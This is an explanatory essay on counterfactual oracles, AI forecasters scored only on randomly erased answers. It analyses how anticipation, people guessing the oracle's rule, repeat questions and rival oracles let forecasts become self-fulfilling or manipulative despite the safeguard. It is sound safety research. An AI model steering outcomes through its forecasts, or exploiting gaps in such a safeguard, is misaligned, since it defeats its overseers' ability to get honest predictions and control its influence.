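Evidence on waiting comes mainly from finance. *The Pre-FOMC Announcement Drift* (Lucca and Moench, 2015) found that American share prices tended to rise shortly before the Federal Reserve's scheduled interest-rate decisions, when nobody outside the Fed yet knew the outcome. Economists have since examined whether the pattern lasted. *Political Uncertainty and Corporate Investment Cycles* (Julio and Yook, 2012) found that companies invest less in election years.

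Both results show people acting on the expectation of news, but neither measures what would happen if the news never came. Investors before a Federal Reserve meeting know what time they will learn the outcome, unlike the builders in the steel example after an unannounced erasure.

The awaited event also has effects beyond the information it gives people. The Federal Reserve's decision sets an interest rate, and an election chooses a government. A company that delays building a factory until after the vote may want to know what its taxes will be, which the vote helps decide. An oracle's forecast of the steel price decides nothing by itself, so builders would have less reason to wait for it, unless they expected other builders to act on it.

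Credit-rating reviews look more like a consultation. A rating agency sometimes announces a review of a company's rating before it has reached a result. For a while, investors know that an expert is examining the company but not what the expert thinks. If the company's bonds fall on the day of the announcement, they fall before the agency has given its answer.

Even so, the size of the fall doesn't isolate the effect of being under review. Agencies often open a review because of something investors can also see, such as a merger or a bad set of accounts. The agency may also announce whether it is considering a higher or a lower rating, which reveals part of the answer. A cleaner case would need an agency that reviewed companies for no particular reason, gave no hint of the result, and sometimes discarded it.

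None of the people in these studies were waiting for an AI's forecast. People might wait longer for a machine with a good record than for a committee, or they might wait less time because they could consult another machine.

### How anticipation distorts a before-and-after comparison

Economists usually estimate an announcement's effect by comparing the periods before and after it, using a group that got no announcement to account for other changes. This works only if people behave, until the announcement comes, as they would if none were coming, an assumption economists call "no anticipation". Malani and Reif (2015), in *Interpreting Pre-Trends as Anticipation*, show that estimates are biased when researchers ignore anticipation that occurred.

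Suppose the builders normally order 100 tonnes of steel a day. When their association consults the oracle, they hold back and order only 90. Then the forecast predicts falling prices, and orders drop to 80. In a neighbouring region, where nobody asked anything, orders stay at 100 throughout.

An economist who measures from the day of publication sees orders fall from 90 to 80 tonnes a day and reports that the forecast reduced them by ten. The whole consultation reduced them by 20, but the first ten were lost before publication, so the baseline of 90 already excludes them.

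Anticipation can also make the estimate too large. If the forecast had predicted rising prices and orders had jumped to 115 tonnes, the economist would have reported a gain of 25 tonnes, when orders were only 15 above their normal level. The error is ten tonnes in both cases. It makes the estimate too small if people react to the answer in the same direction as they reacted to the wait, and too large otherwise.

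In the terms used for oracles, the economist has measured the content effect, if builders who never got the answer would have kept ordering 90 tonnes. The ten tonnes in the baseline are the residual influence.

Measuring from the day before anyone heard about the question would include the whole fall in orders, from 100 to 80 tonnes, but would be right only if the question caused the first ten-tonne drop. As with the regulator's banks, the association may have asked because orders were already falling, and the daily figures would look the same.

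Randomly erasing answers would settle part of this. Suppose the association consults the oracle many times, each answer is due after one day, and the device erases a fifth of the answers without telling anyone. The builders can't know on the first day whether an answer will come, so they should behave the same that day whether or not it is later erased, whatever caused the dip. From the second day on, the two groups of occasions differ only in whether an answer arrived. If orders stay at 90 for a week on the erased occasions and then return to 100, the builders waited a week. If orders stay at 90 for the full three months, either the builders waited unusually long or the oracle didn't cause the slide.

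## What happens when people can guess what the oracle would have said?

The builders in the steel example wait because they don't know what the oracle would have told them. People who have read its last fifty forecasts, or who can run a similar model, may not need to wait, because they can work out the erased answer and act on it. Erasing one answer doesn't hide the answering rule, the oracle's general way of turning questions into answers.

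### One answer and the rule behind it

The same distinction comes up in machine learning research on performative prediction (forecasts that change what they forecast). *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes a bank whose model scores loan applicants. A single prediction can have an effect, because a bad score can raise an applicant's interest rate, which makes default more likely. But customers who know that the bank uses a model may also change how they pay their bills before they apply. If the bank deleted every score unread, these customers would still have changed their habits.

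In *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity*, Kim and Perdomo (2022) write h for a decision rule and h(x) for its decision about person x. In their example, a school district uses software to estimate how likely each student is to graduate, and gives extra help to students with low estimates. The estimate h(x) affects whether that student graduates, but not her earlier test scores. They study only how the decision about a person affects that person's outcome, and set aside the effects of the rule h on the whole population. Erasing an oracle's answer removes the effects of h(x) but not the effects of h.

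People's ability to guess the oracle's answer changes how to read the equation behind the counterfactual oracle, E(F|E,o) = E(F|E). Suppose everyone has learned from earlier answers that the oracle forecasts a profit of about 10 for companies of a certain kind. If it printed 3 once and that answer was erased, nothing would change, so the equation holds. But if the oracle's rule were to print 3 for all such companies, people would have learned to expect 3 and behaved differently. When the equation includes the rule h, it becomes E(F|E,o,h) = E(F|E,h). The expected value of F can therefore depend on the rule, even though it doesn't depend on the hidden answer o.

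A trader with a copy of the oracle can predict the erased answer without seeing any earlier ones. The copy's answer matches the erased one because the same rule produced both, not because one caused the other. The trader could also act before anyone asked the oracle, so comparing times when someone asked with times when no one did would miss some of the rule's influence.

The influence of a rule is also hard to measure by experiment. Kim and Perdomo's learning method uses data with randomly assigned predictions. This reveals the effect of each prediction, but nobody can guess a randomly chosen answer. To study guessing, experimenters would have to vary the rule itself, for example by giving two regions differently trained oracles.

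### Adding guessers to the company experiment

Armstrong and O'Rourke have no guessers in their simulation of 26 companies, so the following calculation extends their model and doesn't report their results. Let x be a company's profit when nobody acts on a forecast. In the original experiment, a company whose forecast o people read makes 0.7x + 0.6o. Now let a share λ of investors and customers guess the erased forecast correctly and act as if they had read it. The rest act as if there were no forecast. The profit on an erased occasion is then

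(1 − λ)x + λ(0.7x + 0.6o).

The oracle trains on these profits, so its forecast moves towards them. The profits move too, because the guessers learn what the oracle now tends to say. Both stop moving when the forecast equals the profit, which happens at

o = x(1 − 0.3λ)/(1 − 0.6λ).

Suppose everybody guesses the oracle's forecast for the company with x = 6. The oracle first forecasts 6, and people who guess this raise the profit to 7.8. After retraining, the oracle forecasts 7.8, and the profit rises to 8.88. The next round raises it to about 9.53. Each round closes 40% of the remaining distance to 10.5, so the profit converges to that value.

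| Share who guess (λ) | Forecast, and profit if erased | Profit if people read it | Residual influence | Content effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 7.8 | 0 | 1.8 |
| 0.1 | 6.19 | 7.91 | 0.19 | 1.72 |
| 0.5 | 7.29 | 8.57 | 1.29 | 1.29 |
| 0.9 | 9.52 | 9.91 | 3.52 | 0.39 |
| 1 | 10.5 | 10.5 | 4.5 | 0 |

The table assumes that the company makes 6 if nobody asks. When everybody guesses, the oracle reports the full self-fulfilling value of 10.5, although nobody read an answer in any of the episodes that trained it. The content effect is zero because readers learn nothing they hadn't already guessed.

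The oracle's operators might mistake this for an improvement. From the original gap of 1.8, they could at least tell that people were reacting to the forecast. When everyone guesses the forecast, it is exactly right whether or not anyone reads it. The only sign of trouble would be the profit of a company nobody had asked about.

Each guesser who buys raises the profit that the oracle learns to forecast, and the other guessers then act on the higher forecast. As a result, the first tenth of the public to start guessing adds only 0.19 to the forecast, while the last tenth adds 0.98.

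The oracle can reach this result without aiming for it. Kehrenberg and colleagues distinguish a stable model, which is the best one for the data its own use produces, from an optimal model, which has the lowest error once its effects on the data are counted. If the world's reaction is smooth enough, repeated retraining finds a stable model, but finding an optimal one usually requires exploring how the world would respond to many different models. Oesterheld and colleagues also conclude that repeated retraining leads to or near fixed points. An oracle trained this way can drift to 10.5 just by following the profits it observes.

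### When several forecasts would come true

The company experiment has only one fixed point, meaning one forecast that matches the outcome it leads to. Oesterheld and colleagues note that a continuous reaction to forecasts always has at least one fixed point, and that it has exactly one if a change in the forecast always changes the outcome by a smaller amount. For the companies, raising the guessed forecast by 1 raises the erased profit by 0.6λ, which is at most 0.6.

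If every depositor can guess the newspaper's forecast of a bank run, the forecast's three fixed points (10%, 60% and 90%) are still fixed points when the forecast is erased. The oracle's early answers determine which one it reaches, even when the bank's finances are the same. If the oracle starts at 50%, the chance of a run is 47.6%, and retraining lowers the forecast towards 10%. If it starts at 70%, the chance is 71.8%, and retraining raises the forecast towards 90%.

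Suppose that the chance of a run is 10% when no depositors guess, and that it moves towards the newspaper example's curve in proportion to the share who do. The higher fixed points then exist only if about 97% of depositors guess. That is reassuring, but it depends on readers responding only mildly to forecasts. In this example, the chance of a run after a forecast is never far above the forecast.

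If panic sets in more abruptly, a high forecast can make itself accurate with fewer depositors guessing it. Suppose the chance of a run is 95% if all depositors believe the forecast is above 50%, and 10% if they believe it is lower. If half of them guess the forecast and the effect is again proportional, a forecast above 50% leads to a run 52.5% of the time. Both 52.5% and 10% are then accurate forecasts. The higher forecast becomes possible once about 47% of depositors guess.

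### People who act against their guess

Some people want to prove forecasts wrong. *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (Ismael, 2019) discusses a box with a red and a green light that receives a prediction of which light it will flash, then flashes the other one. Such a box is easy to build, and no amount of computing power lets a predictor get the answer right, because the predictor has to reveal its prediction before the box acts. Ismael concludes that even in a deterministic world, no predictor that is part of that world can foresee everything.

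Erasure protects an oracle from this box, since nobody feeds the box the answer. However, Ismael also mentions a version by the philosopher Michael Scriven, who introduced the puzzle in 1965. In that version the device receives no prediction. It has the same information as the predictor, simulates the predictor's calculation and does the opposite of the result. The outcome then depends partly on which of them calculates faster. A contrarian trader with a copy of the oracle would act like this device, and erasing the oracle's answer would not hinder her.

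If the oracle must answer yes or no, someone who always guesses its answer correctly and does the opposite makes it wrong every time. A numerical forecast can still come true. Kehrenberg and colleagues give the example of a navigation app that names the fastest way home from a concert, and so many drivers follow it that the road jams. Suppose instead that the device erases the forecast and drivers guess how long the app predicted a back road would take. The shorter their guess, the more of them take that road. If they guess correctly and the drive takes 45 minutes minus half the guessed time, a forecast of 30 minutes comes true. If the oracle first forecasts 20 minutes and then always forecasts the last drive time, the drives take 35 minutes, then 27.5, then 31.25, and approach 30.

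With stronger reactions, this process can fail to settle. If the drive takes 75 minutes minus one and a half times the guess, a forecast of 30 minutes would still come true. But an oracle that starts at 28 and adopts each outcome as its next forecast goes to 33, then 25.5, then 36.75, getting further from 30 each time. If it moved only a tenth of the way towards each new outcome, it would reach 30. So whether contrarians make the oracle's forecasts swing can depend on how fast it learns.

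Most crowds probably contain both followers and contrarians, whose effects partly cancel. An oracle's forecast could then look undisturbed even though many people had acted on guesses about it.

### A predictor with no model of itself

A predictor can make self-fulfilling forecasts even if it has no representation of itself and so can't reason about the effects of its own answers. This can happen if it knows of some system whose forecasts usually come true.

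A predictor might work by drafting a story about the coming month and revising whatever looks implausible until the whole story is consistent. Its data show that the regulator has a machine with an excellent forecasting record, but not how the machine works or that it is the predictor itself. In one draft, the machine forecasts that a bank is safe, depositors guess this, and the bank survives a few withdrawals. In another, the machine forecasts a collapse, depositors guess that, and they empty the bank. Both drafts are plausible. Drafts in which the machine is wrong conflict with its record, so the predictor revises them. The remaining drafts are the fixed points, in which the forecast comes true after people have reacted to it.

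The same thing can happen if the predictor models another predictor, which models a third, and so on until the last one runs out of computing power and gives no forecast. In the company experiment with universal guessing, the company makes 6 if there is no forecast, so the predictor one level up answers 6. The next calculates how people would respond to 6 and answers 7.8, and the one above that answers 8.88. These are the same numbers as in the rounds of retraining, but here the predictor computes them all while answering a single question.

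Both paths depend on how the predictor reasons. If it worked strictly forward in time, it would first estimate what the machine will say from the facts the machine has, and then how people will respond. It would have no reason to revise its estimate of the machine's forecast to fit the outcome. But to reason this way, it would have to know something about how the machine reaches its forecasts, which it can't learn from a good track record. Even the predictor that revises its story might settle on a slightly inconsistent one if every consistent story was implausible for other reasons.

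### Do people act on predictions they haven't seen?

A series of experiments from 2025 and 2026 tested this with a version of Newcomb's problem, a thought experiment about a predictor that fills a box according to what it expects you to choose. In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, Naito and Shirado (2026) let online participants take either two boxes, A and B, or only Box B. Box A always held $1. Box B held $3 if an AI had predicted that the participant would take only Box B, and nothing if it had predicted that they would take both. Participants learned that the AI had already made its prediction, but they didn't see it before choosing.

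Taking both boxes pays a dollar more, whatever is in Box B. In the first study, 41 of 100 participants still took only Box B, compared with 26 of 100 in a group that believed a random wheel had filled the box. The gap was larger in the second study, which had 601 participants. With a random generator, 15.3% took only Box B, compared with 45.0% with the AI, or 42.0% if participants had first chatted with a chatbot that asked about their attitudes to luck and risk. In the two studies together, the AI multiplied the odds of giving up the guaranteed dollar by 3.39 (95% confidence interval 2.45 to 4.70).

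No AI had predicted anything. In the first study, for example, the software put $3 in Box B for everyone in the AI group. There was no prediction to leak, so participants were responding only to their belief that one existed. Converted in the same way as the survey results, the effect is about 0.67 standard deviations, nearly ten times the most credible average effect of just asking people a question.

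But the boxes also gave participants a motive that an erased forecast usually doesn't, because the supposed prediction decided how much money was in front of them. Nobody is paid according to an erased forecast of a bank's failure. A third study, with 303 participants, used imaginary situations closer to ordinary life, such as deciding whether to turn down a job interview when another employer had already predicted whether you would look elsewhere. Participants made the equivalent of the one-box choice in 10.6% of cases without a prediction, 26.7% with an AI's prediction and 36.6% with a human expert's, so the effect isn't specific to AI.

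Participants' beliefs about the AI's accuracy don't fully explain their choices. If you treat your own choice as evidence of what the AI predicted, taking Box B alone pays better on average only if the AI is right more than two-thirds of the time. In the second study, participants estimated its accuracy at 62% or 63% on average, and those who took only Box B gave similar estimates to those who took both boxes.

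Some participants tried to do the opposite of what they thought the AI expected. They guessed that it expected them to be cautious and take both boxes to get the sure dollar, so they took only Box B. By their own reasoning this was a mistake, because the AI would have left Box B empty if it expected that.

In Naito and Shirado's fourth study, 201 participants played five rounds and saw the software's prediction after each choice, so they could learn its rule and guess the next prediction. For half of them, the software always predicted that they would take both boxes. Anyone who noticed this had good reason to take both, which confirmed the prediction, and the share taking only Box B fell over the rounds to 30.6%. For the other half, the software always predicted that they would take one box. Noticing this should have led people to take both and prove the prediction wrong, but their choices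 hardly changed. Across all participants, the software's accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2% because people adapted to a fixed rule, as the guessers do in the company example.

The timing of people's decisions matters too. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) points out that players in Newcomb's problem need time to think after the predictor has set up the boxes, because earlier thinking might influence the prediction. Similarly, if depositors have settled habits of reacting to the oracle, it can learn them before it answers. If they change their minds afterwards, its answer stays the same, and the forecast is accurate only if the oracle foresaw the change.

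### Acting on a wrong guess

*Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025) describes a guessing game in which 72 students each picked a number from 0 to 100. In each group of three players, the prize went to whoever came closest to two-thirds of the group's average. Perfectly rational players who expected the same of one another would all pick 0. Students picked 29 on average against other students, and 23 against two chatbots whose picks they couldn't see. The share picking 0 was 4.2% against students and 15.3% against the chatbots. Most of the eleven students who picked 0 against the chatbots expected them to reason their way to 0, and four expected them to cooperate.

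Both chatbots, ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2, had picked 50. Because a 0 beats two 50s in this game, the students' mistake caused no losses they could learn from. The sample was small, and everyone played against humans first. Excluding the session that began with the comparable human game shrinks the difference in averages from 6 to about 4, which is no longer statistically significant.

People can therefore change an erased outcome without knowing the oracle's rule. If everybody wrongly believes that the oracle forecast a profit of 20 for the company with x = 6, the company makes 4.2 + 12 = 16.2, and an oracle that accounts for this belief forecasts 16.2. The error would probably shrink once people had read a few real forecasts. They would expect lower profits, which would lower the actual profits, and the forecasts would fall towards 10.5, but not to 6.

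### What makes an oracle hard to guess

People can predict some algorithms much better than others. In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) showed 1,250 people social media posts that one of 25 algorithms had ranked. After some practice with feedback, participants predicted which of two new posts the algorithm would rank higher. They were right 85% of the time when the algorithm used a concept that came readily to mind, combined everything into a single idea, and applied that idea much as a person would. For the other algorithms, they were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

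Complexity made little difference to how well people could predict a measure. They could predict a large language model's ratings of writing quality, but not a simple count of words like "I" and "me", because counting them rarely occurred to anyone. An oracle would be easy to guess if it rated banks by how sound they look, even if it worked in a complex way, and hard to guess if it weighed dozens of unrelated signals.

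A crowd that guesses with 85% accuracy pushes much harder toward the oracle's answer than one that guesses with 54% accuracy. If the question is yes-or-no and everyone acts on their guess with equal force, each person who guesses wrong cancels out one who guesses right. That leaves a net push equal to 70% of the crowd at 85% accuracy, but only 8% at 54%.

This suggests that guesses are least reliable where an oracle is most useful. People usually consult an oracle because they can't work out the answer themselves, and if it predicts better than they do, its answer will often differ from theirs. Questions with self-fulfilling answers are an exception. Whether a sound bank suffers a run may depend less on hidden facts than on what its depositors expect, and if everyone around them is already talking about a run, they can guess that the oracle will forecast one.

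Private inputs also make guessing harder. If a regulator gives the oracle a bank's confidential accounts, an outsider with an identical model still lacks the data, though she may still guess well if the accounts contain no surprises. Retraining or replacing the model makes earlier answers a less reliable guide, so guessing is harder at least until people have read enough new ones. But rare erasure makes guessing easier, because if the device erases one answer in a hundred, the public can study the other 99.

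To measure how guessable their oracle is, operators could pay a sample of outsiders to predict each answer before it arrives, then compare the predictions with the answers, including the erased ones that only the automatic scorer receives. This would show how many people can guess the answer, but not how many would act on it. The operators would have to keep the predictions secret, because publishing them would give everyone else a substitute for the erased answer.

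## What happens when people ask again or turn to another oracle?

People who can't guess an erased answer can try to get it by asking again. By 2012, participants in online discussions of oracle AI had raised this as an objection to having an oracle forecast what happens if its answer is discarded. They pointed out that somebody will then ask a later copy the same question, so the oracle has to forecast a world in which people read the second answer.

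### Why users must not ask twice

In *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong (2017) tells users whose answer is erased to wait until the outcome is known and the oracle has received its reward before they ask again. He calls this crucial because users' behavior after an erasure determines the oracle's answers on every other occasion. If the device erases one answer in a hundred, asking again too soon after that erasure distorts the other 99 forecasts.

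In symbols, let E₁ and E₂ be the events that the device erases the first and the second answer. The users want E(F|E₁,E₂), the expected value of F when nobody reads either answer. But the first oracle earns its reward whenever the device erases its own answer, so it reports E(F|E₁). If ε is the chance of an erasure, and users ask once more after losing an answer, then

E(F|E₁) = (1 − ε) × E(F|E₁, not E₂) + ε × E(F|E₁,E₂).

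If ε is 1%, then 99% of the first oracle's target comes from worlds in which people read the second answer, and the other 1% comes from the quantity the users wanted.

The company makes 6 when nobody reads a forecast, so the second oracle reports 6 if nobody will ask a third time. People read that forecast 99 times in 100, and the company then makes 7.8, so the first oracle reports 0.99 × 7.8 + 0.01 × 6, or about 7.78. Each further repeat that users allow raises the first forecast.

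| Repeats allowed | First oracle's forecast | Chance of losing every answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 1 in 100 |
| 1 | 7.78 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 2 | 8.86 | 1 in a million |
| 3 | 9.51 | 1 in 100 million |

The table assumes that the oracles know how many times the users have already asked. An oracle that can't tell a repeat from a first request has to give the same answer to both. If its users keep asking until they get an answer, they eventually read a forecast after every erasure, so the oracle learns only from profits that its own published forecasts have raised. Its forecast settles at 10.5, the self-fulfilling value, as it does when everybody can guess the answer.

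A ban on asking again is still worth having even if users sometimes break it. Suppose that users keep asking until they get an answer after a share λ of erasures, and drop the question after the rest. The forecast then follows nearly the same formula as when a share λ of the public could guess it, so persisting after a tenth of erasures raises the forecast only from 6 to about 6.19.

For some questions, asking again does no harm. Suppose a student will pass her exam unless an oracle tells her she'll fail. The last oracle she might consult forecasts a pass, and she passes whether or not she reads the forecast. The oracle before it therefore forecasts a pass too, and so does every earlier one. The ban matters only when publishing an accurate forecast of the undisturbed outcome would change that outcome, as it does for the companies.

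### Assuming that every later answer disappears too

When Armstrong announced his design in the post *Oracle paper*, a reader suggested that the oracle could assume people will ignore all its future answers as well as the current one. Nobody would then need to stop users from asking again. Armstrong replied that this might work, but that the oracle would then base everything it said on a world in which the user asks n times and loses every answer. That world has probability εⁿ, and the user in it would probably behave in "very frustrated" ways.

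Long runs of erased answers are too rare to provide enough training data. Suppose users ask 1,000 different questions a day, the oracle erases 1% of its answers, and users ask again whenever they lose one. Two erasures in a row would happen about every ten days, three in a row about every three years, and four in a row about once in 270 years. For longer runs, the oracle would have no examples and would have to extrapolate from shorter ones, and nobody could check the result. If users kept asking until they got an answer, the world in which they never get one would have probability zero.

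The user's frustration would remain a problem even with unlimited data. A regulator might ask five times whether a bank will fail and lose all five answers. The chance of that with a working device is one in ten billion. If there was even a one-in-a-million chance beforehand that the device was stuck, the regulator should now think it is about 10,000 times more likely to be stuck than working. It might call in engineers, suspect sabotage or postpone a decision about the bank, and any of these could alarm depositors more than the original inquiry did. The repair removes the content effect of all n answers, but it probably increases the residual influence, because the oracle now forecasts the consequences of n unanswered requests instead of one.

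Armstrong preferred to keep the ban and lower ε. If a user may ask twice at ε = 1%, the chance that both answers are erased is one in 10,000. Lowering ε to one in 10,000 gives a user who asks only once the same chance of ending up without an answer, and the oracle still forecasts 6 for the company.

However, lower erasure rates have drawbacks. Collecting the 380 erasures for the earlier bank experiment would take 3.8 million questions instead of 38,000. The suspicious depositors in the earlier example would also expect about 400 false erasure notices for each genuine one.

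The operators could make one random draw per question rather than one per request. If the device erased an answer, it would also erase the answer to every repeat of the question until the outcome was known. The chance of losing all the answers would be ε, however often users asked, and users who understood the rule would have no reason to ask again.

This requires the device to recognise a repeated question. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein expect operators to want all their questions answered, and so to ask again by rewording a question or splitting it into parts. A regulator who can't learn whether a bank will fail might ask whether it will survive, what its deposits will be in four weeks, or whether a rival will buy it. These answers are logically connected to the erased one, so any of them can reveal part of it.

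### Two companies with an oracle each

The same problem can arise without anyone asking twice. In Hudson and Treutlein's example, OpenAI and DeepMind have each built a counterfactual oracle, and both ask about semiconductor prices. OpenAI's oracle forecasts the price as if nobody will see its own answer but people will see the answer from DeepMind's oracle. DeepMind's oracle makes the same assumptions with the companies reversed.

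Let f(p) be the price that results when people read a forecast of p. If we ignore the rare occasions when both answers are erased, OpenAI's oracle should report a = f(b), where b is DeepMind's forecast, and DeepMind's should report b = f(a). Oracles that agree on a fixed point have no reason to change their answers, but if they agree on any other forecast, each does, because the price that follows from the other's forecast differs from its own. Hudson and Treutlein conclude that only fixed points are stable, and that the two oracles will search through possible forecasts until they find a fixed point or run out of computing power.

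Their conclusion holds if higher forecasts lead to higher prices. Suppose a were lower than b. Then f(a) couldn't be higher than f(b). Since f(a) = b and f(b) = a, b couldn't be higher than a, which contradicts the assumption. The same argument rules out a being higher than b, so the two forecasts must be equal. That means a = f(a), so a is a fixed point.

It can fail if people react against the forecast. Suppose chip makers use forecasts to plan production. If they expect a price of $80 or more, they expand and the price falls to $60. If they expect less, they cut back and it rises to $100. No forecast that everyone reads can come true, so there is no fixed point. But OpenAI's oracle can still settle on $100 and DeepMind's on $60. When the device hides OpenAI's answer, the chip makers read DeepMind's forecast of $60 and cut back, so the price rises to $100. When it hides DeepMind's, they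 read OpenAI's forecast of $100 and expand, so the price falls to $60. In both cases the hidden forecast, which is the one the operators score, is correct.

For the company that makes 6, two oracles do almost as badly as one oracle with no erasure. In this example, each oracle erases one answer in a hundred, independently of the other, and the public reacts to whichever forecast it can read. Both oracles end up forecasting 10.39, although either would have forecast 6 on its own.

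A third or fourth oracle makes little difference, because with two, the public nearly always has an answer to read. Hudson and Treutlein write that losing any one member hardly affects a collection of oracles, so hiding one oracle's answer is no longer much of a safeguard. They find a similar problem if each oracle forecasts a world in which it doesn't exist. With n oracles, each one responds to the forecasts of the n − 1 others, and the answer is n steps along the path to a fixed point. In the company example, one, two and three such oracles would give 6, 7.8 and 8.88, the same answers as the rounds of retraining when everybody guesses.

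OpenAI's oracle is correct to forecast 10.39 for the case where OpenAI doesn't ask, provided that DeepMind would have consulted its own oracle anyway. People would then have read DeepMind's forecast whether or not OpenAI asked, and the company would have made 10.39 on average in either case, so the residual influence of OpenAI's consultation is zero. The answer of 10.39 would be a mistake if DeepMind had asked only because it heard that OpenAI was asking. In both cases, the two companies have lost the protection against self-fulfilling forecasts. If several fixed points exist, as in the bank run example, their oracles could settle on the worst one without either oracle ever being scored on an answer that people had read.

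### Sharing one random draw

The two oracles influence each other's training because their devices erase answers at different times. A comment on *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* warns that, unless operators agree to use the same random number generator in the same way, their oracles will learn from one another's published answers and eventually make manipulative forecasts. If the operators share a random draw, the devices erase either all the answers or none. Each oracle then learns from occasions when nobody reads any forecast, and both report 6.

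The operators would first have to decide which questions belong to the same draw. Chip prices affect car production, so an oracle that forecasts car sales might have to share a draw with one that forecasts chip prices. If the operators grouped questions too narrowly, published answers to one question would affect the outcomes of another. Grouping them too broadly would mean that a single draw could withhold the answers to questions about much of the economy.

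Timing is harder to handle, because if OpenAI publishes a three-month forecast in January, erasing DeepMind's answer in February won't make people forget OpenAI's. Each draw would have to cover a whole topic for a whole period, such as all forecasts of chip prices for one quarter. At ε = 1%, that topic's forecasts would be erased for one quarter about every 25 years. To get one erased quarter a year, the operators would have to raise ε to 25%, which would regularly leave buyers without any forecast for three months.

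The oracles must also be unable to predict the draw, because Christiano's argument that a system will behave the same in training and in use depends on it. If OpenAI's users learned in January that the device had erased their answer, an oracle with that information could infer that its own February answer would be erased too. So the operators would have to collect every oracle's answers before making the draw, then refuse new questions on the topic until the quarter ended. A company that wanted an answer the same day would have to wait for the slowest participant.

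Even then, each company would have a motive to cheat, because a private forecast of chip prices is most valuable when a shared erasure has left competitors without one. If a company secretly read its oracle's answer and acted on it, its purchases would move the price that all the other oracles were learning to forecast. Honest companies would cause some disturbance too, because they would notice that the whole industry had lost its forecasts at once and might put off orders. The shared draw removes the effect of rival forecasts' content, but it may increase the effects of waiting and speculation.

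### Could anyone enforce a ban in 2026?

A ban on asking again would be easiest to enforce if only one oracle existed. In 2026 several companies sell access to models of roughly similar ability, and people with suitable hardware can run others privately. None of these services hides a random share of its answers, so a user who loses an answer can paste the question into another model within seconds. To prevent this, every provider would need a list of the questions whose answers other providers had erased. Sharing that list would reveal to the whole industry who was asking about what, and a bank named on it might suffer the run that the regulator was worried about.

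No such system would cover people who run a model on their own machines, so a general ban on asking again looks unenforceable for questions anyone can ask, such as the price of steel or the result of an election.

But the ban only has to prevent the extra requests that an erasure prompts, and most of those would come from people who knew about the lost answer and wanted it. Thousands of people might ask other models about steel prices whether or not the builders' association ever consults its oracle. Those forecasts would exist even if nobody in the association asked, so its oracle should take them into account. A substitute answer would also probably change the outcome less if readers trusted it less than the original.

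A single institution with private information has a better chance of preventing people from getting an erased answer another way. If a regulator's question depends on a bank's confidential accounts, a public model that lacks them can't give the same answer. The regulator can lock the question after an erasure, record attempts to rephrase it, and forbid staff to enter the accounts into other systems. These rules would be hardest to follow on the most urgent questions, because a regulator that fears a collapse within days can't easily wait a month for the outcome. It could turn to its own economists instead. That would be harmless if it would have consulted them anyway, but not if it did so only because the oracle's answer was erased.

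An official ban changes the forecasts only if people obey it, because the oracle trains on what actually happens after an erasure. The regulator could estimate the distortion by counting how often erased questions reappear in its own records, though the count would miss any that employees typed into their phones. If one in ten reappeared, and the bank's depositors reacted as mildly as the companies' customers, the distortion would be small.

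## Which other counterfactuals have been proposed, and what does each leave in place?

A ban on asking again is meant to keep people from spoiling the world that the oracle has to predict. Researchers have also suggested having the oracle predict a different world. In Everitt and colleagues' twin diagram of the original design, the two copies of the world separate only when people read the answer, so both contain the question and everyone who heard about it. Other proposals separate the copies at a different point. An earlier split removes more of the residual influence, but it also makes the imagined world less like ours and data about it harder to find.

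We can compare the proposals using the bank from the earlier example, which has a 4% chance of failing if nobody asks and a 9% chance if somebody asks and the device erases the answer. Suppose that news of the question accounts for two of the five extra percentage points, and that waiting, guesses at the answer and alarm at the silence account for one each.

### Returning a blank page

In an early online discussion of oracle AI, one participant suggested that the oracle work out what would happen if it immediately returned a blank page. It could also work out what would happen if people read its answer, and attach a warning when the two results were far apart. For the company that makes 6 if undisturbed and 7.8 after a forecast of 6, readers would see "6" and a note that their reaction might make the forecast wrong.

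A null answer is a fixed output that stands in for a real one, and the simplest is a blank page. Operators could train an oracle with this null answer by giving users a blank page whenever the device erases an answer. Like an announcement of the erasure, the page would end the wait but give people something to react to. They would still know that somebody had asked and could still guess at the missing answer.

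If everyone knows that blanks are random, depositors aren't alarmed by one, and the bank's chance of failing is 7%. If they take the blank for a refusal, their alarm might add three points instead of the one it adds after an ordinary erasure, raising the chance to 10%. Their worry would be justified in some designs, such as the system that Bengio and colleagues propose, which withholds a prediction when releasing it looks too harmful compared with staying silent.

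Heitzig treats the empty answer as a "no-information baseline". In his example, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, and her investors will read the reply. Forecasts of 10%, 80% and 90% would each be accurate if published. If the answer is empty, the chance of success is 40%. An oracle trained on what happens after empty answers would therefore report 40%, but publishing that figure would lower the chance to about 31%.

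Heitzig would have the oracle report a range instead of a single number. If investors react to a range no more extremely than to the values inside it, his rule gives a range between the baseline and the self-fulfilling value that repeated forecasting would reach starting from that baseline. For the startup, the baseline is 40% and the self-fulfilling value is 10%. But the baseline is free of the oracle's influence only if investors read nothing into an empty answer. If a refusal scared some of them off and left the startup with a 30% chance, the rule would give 10% to 30%, and the founder couldn't tell that the refusal had lowered the upper end.

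### Blank screens that exist only in a model

In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, Koen Holtman describes a system that blanks its screen only in a model, not in the real world. The system learns how the world responds to what it displays, and uses what it learns to build a "planning world" in which people see a blank screen whatever it answers. It picks the answer that best predicts events in the planning world, then displays that answer to its real users.

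Real users therefore get every answer, so they never have to wait out an erasure or ask again for a lost answer. However, people in the planning world still know about the question and can react to the blank screen, so a correct forecast has to include those effects. Holtman notes that the problem of people turning to a second oracle also remains.

The main difficulty is learning how people react to a blank screen when the records contain no blank screens. Holtman describes the original design's random erasures as a kind of exploration, in which a system tries an unusual action to gather data. For a design without these erasures, he suggests using records of people getting answers to unrelated questions, because people would learn as little about the current question from such an answer as from a blank screen.

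The two situations are equally uninformative but differ in residual influence. On a day when the oracle answered a question about rainfall, probably nobody had asked it about the bank, so the oracle might learn from records of such days to forecast 4%. In its planning world somebody has asked about the bank, so the correct forecast is 7% or more.

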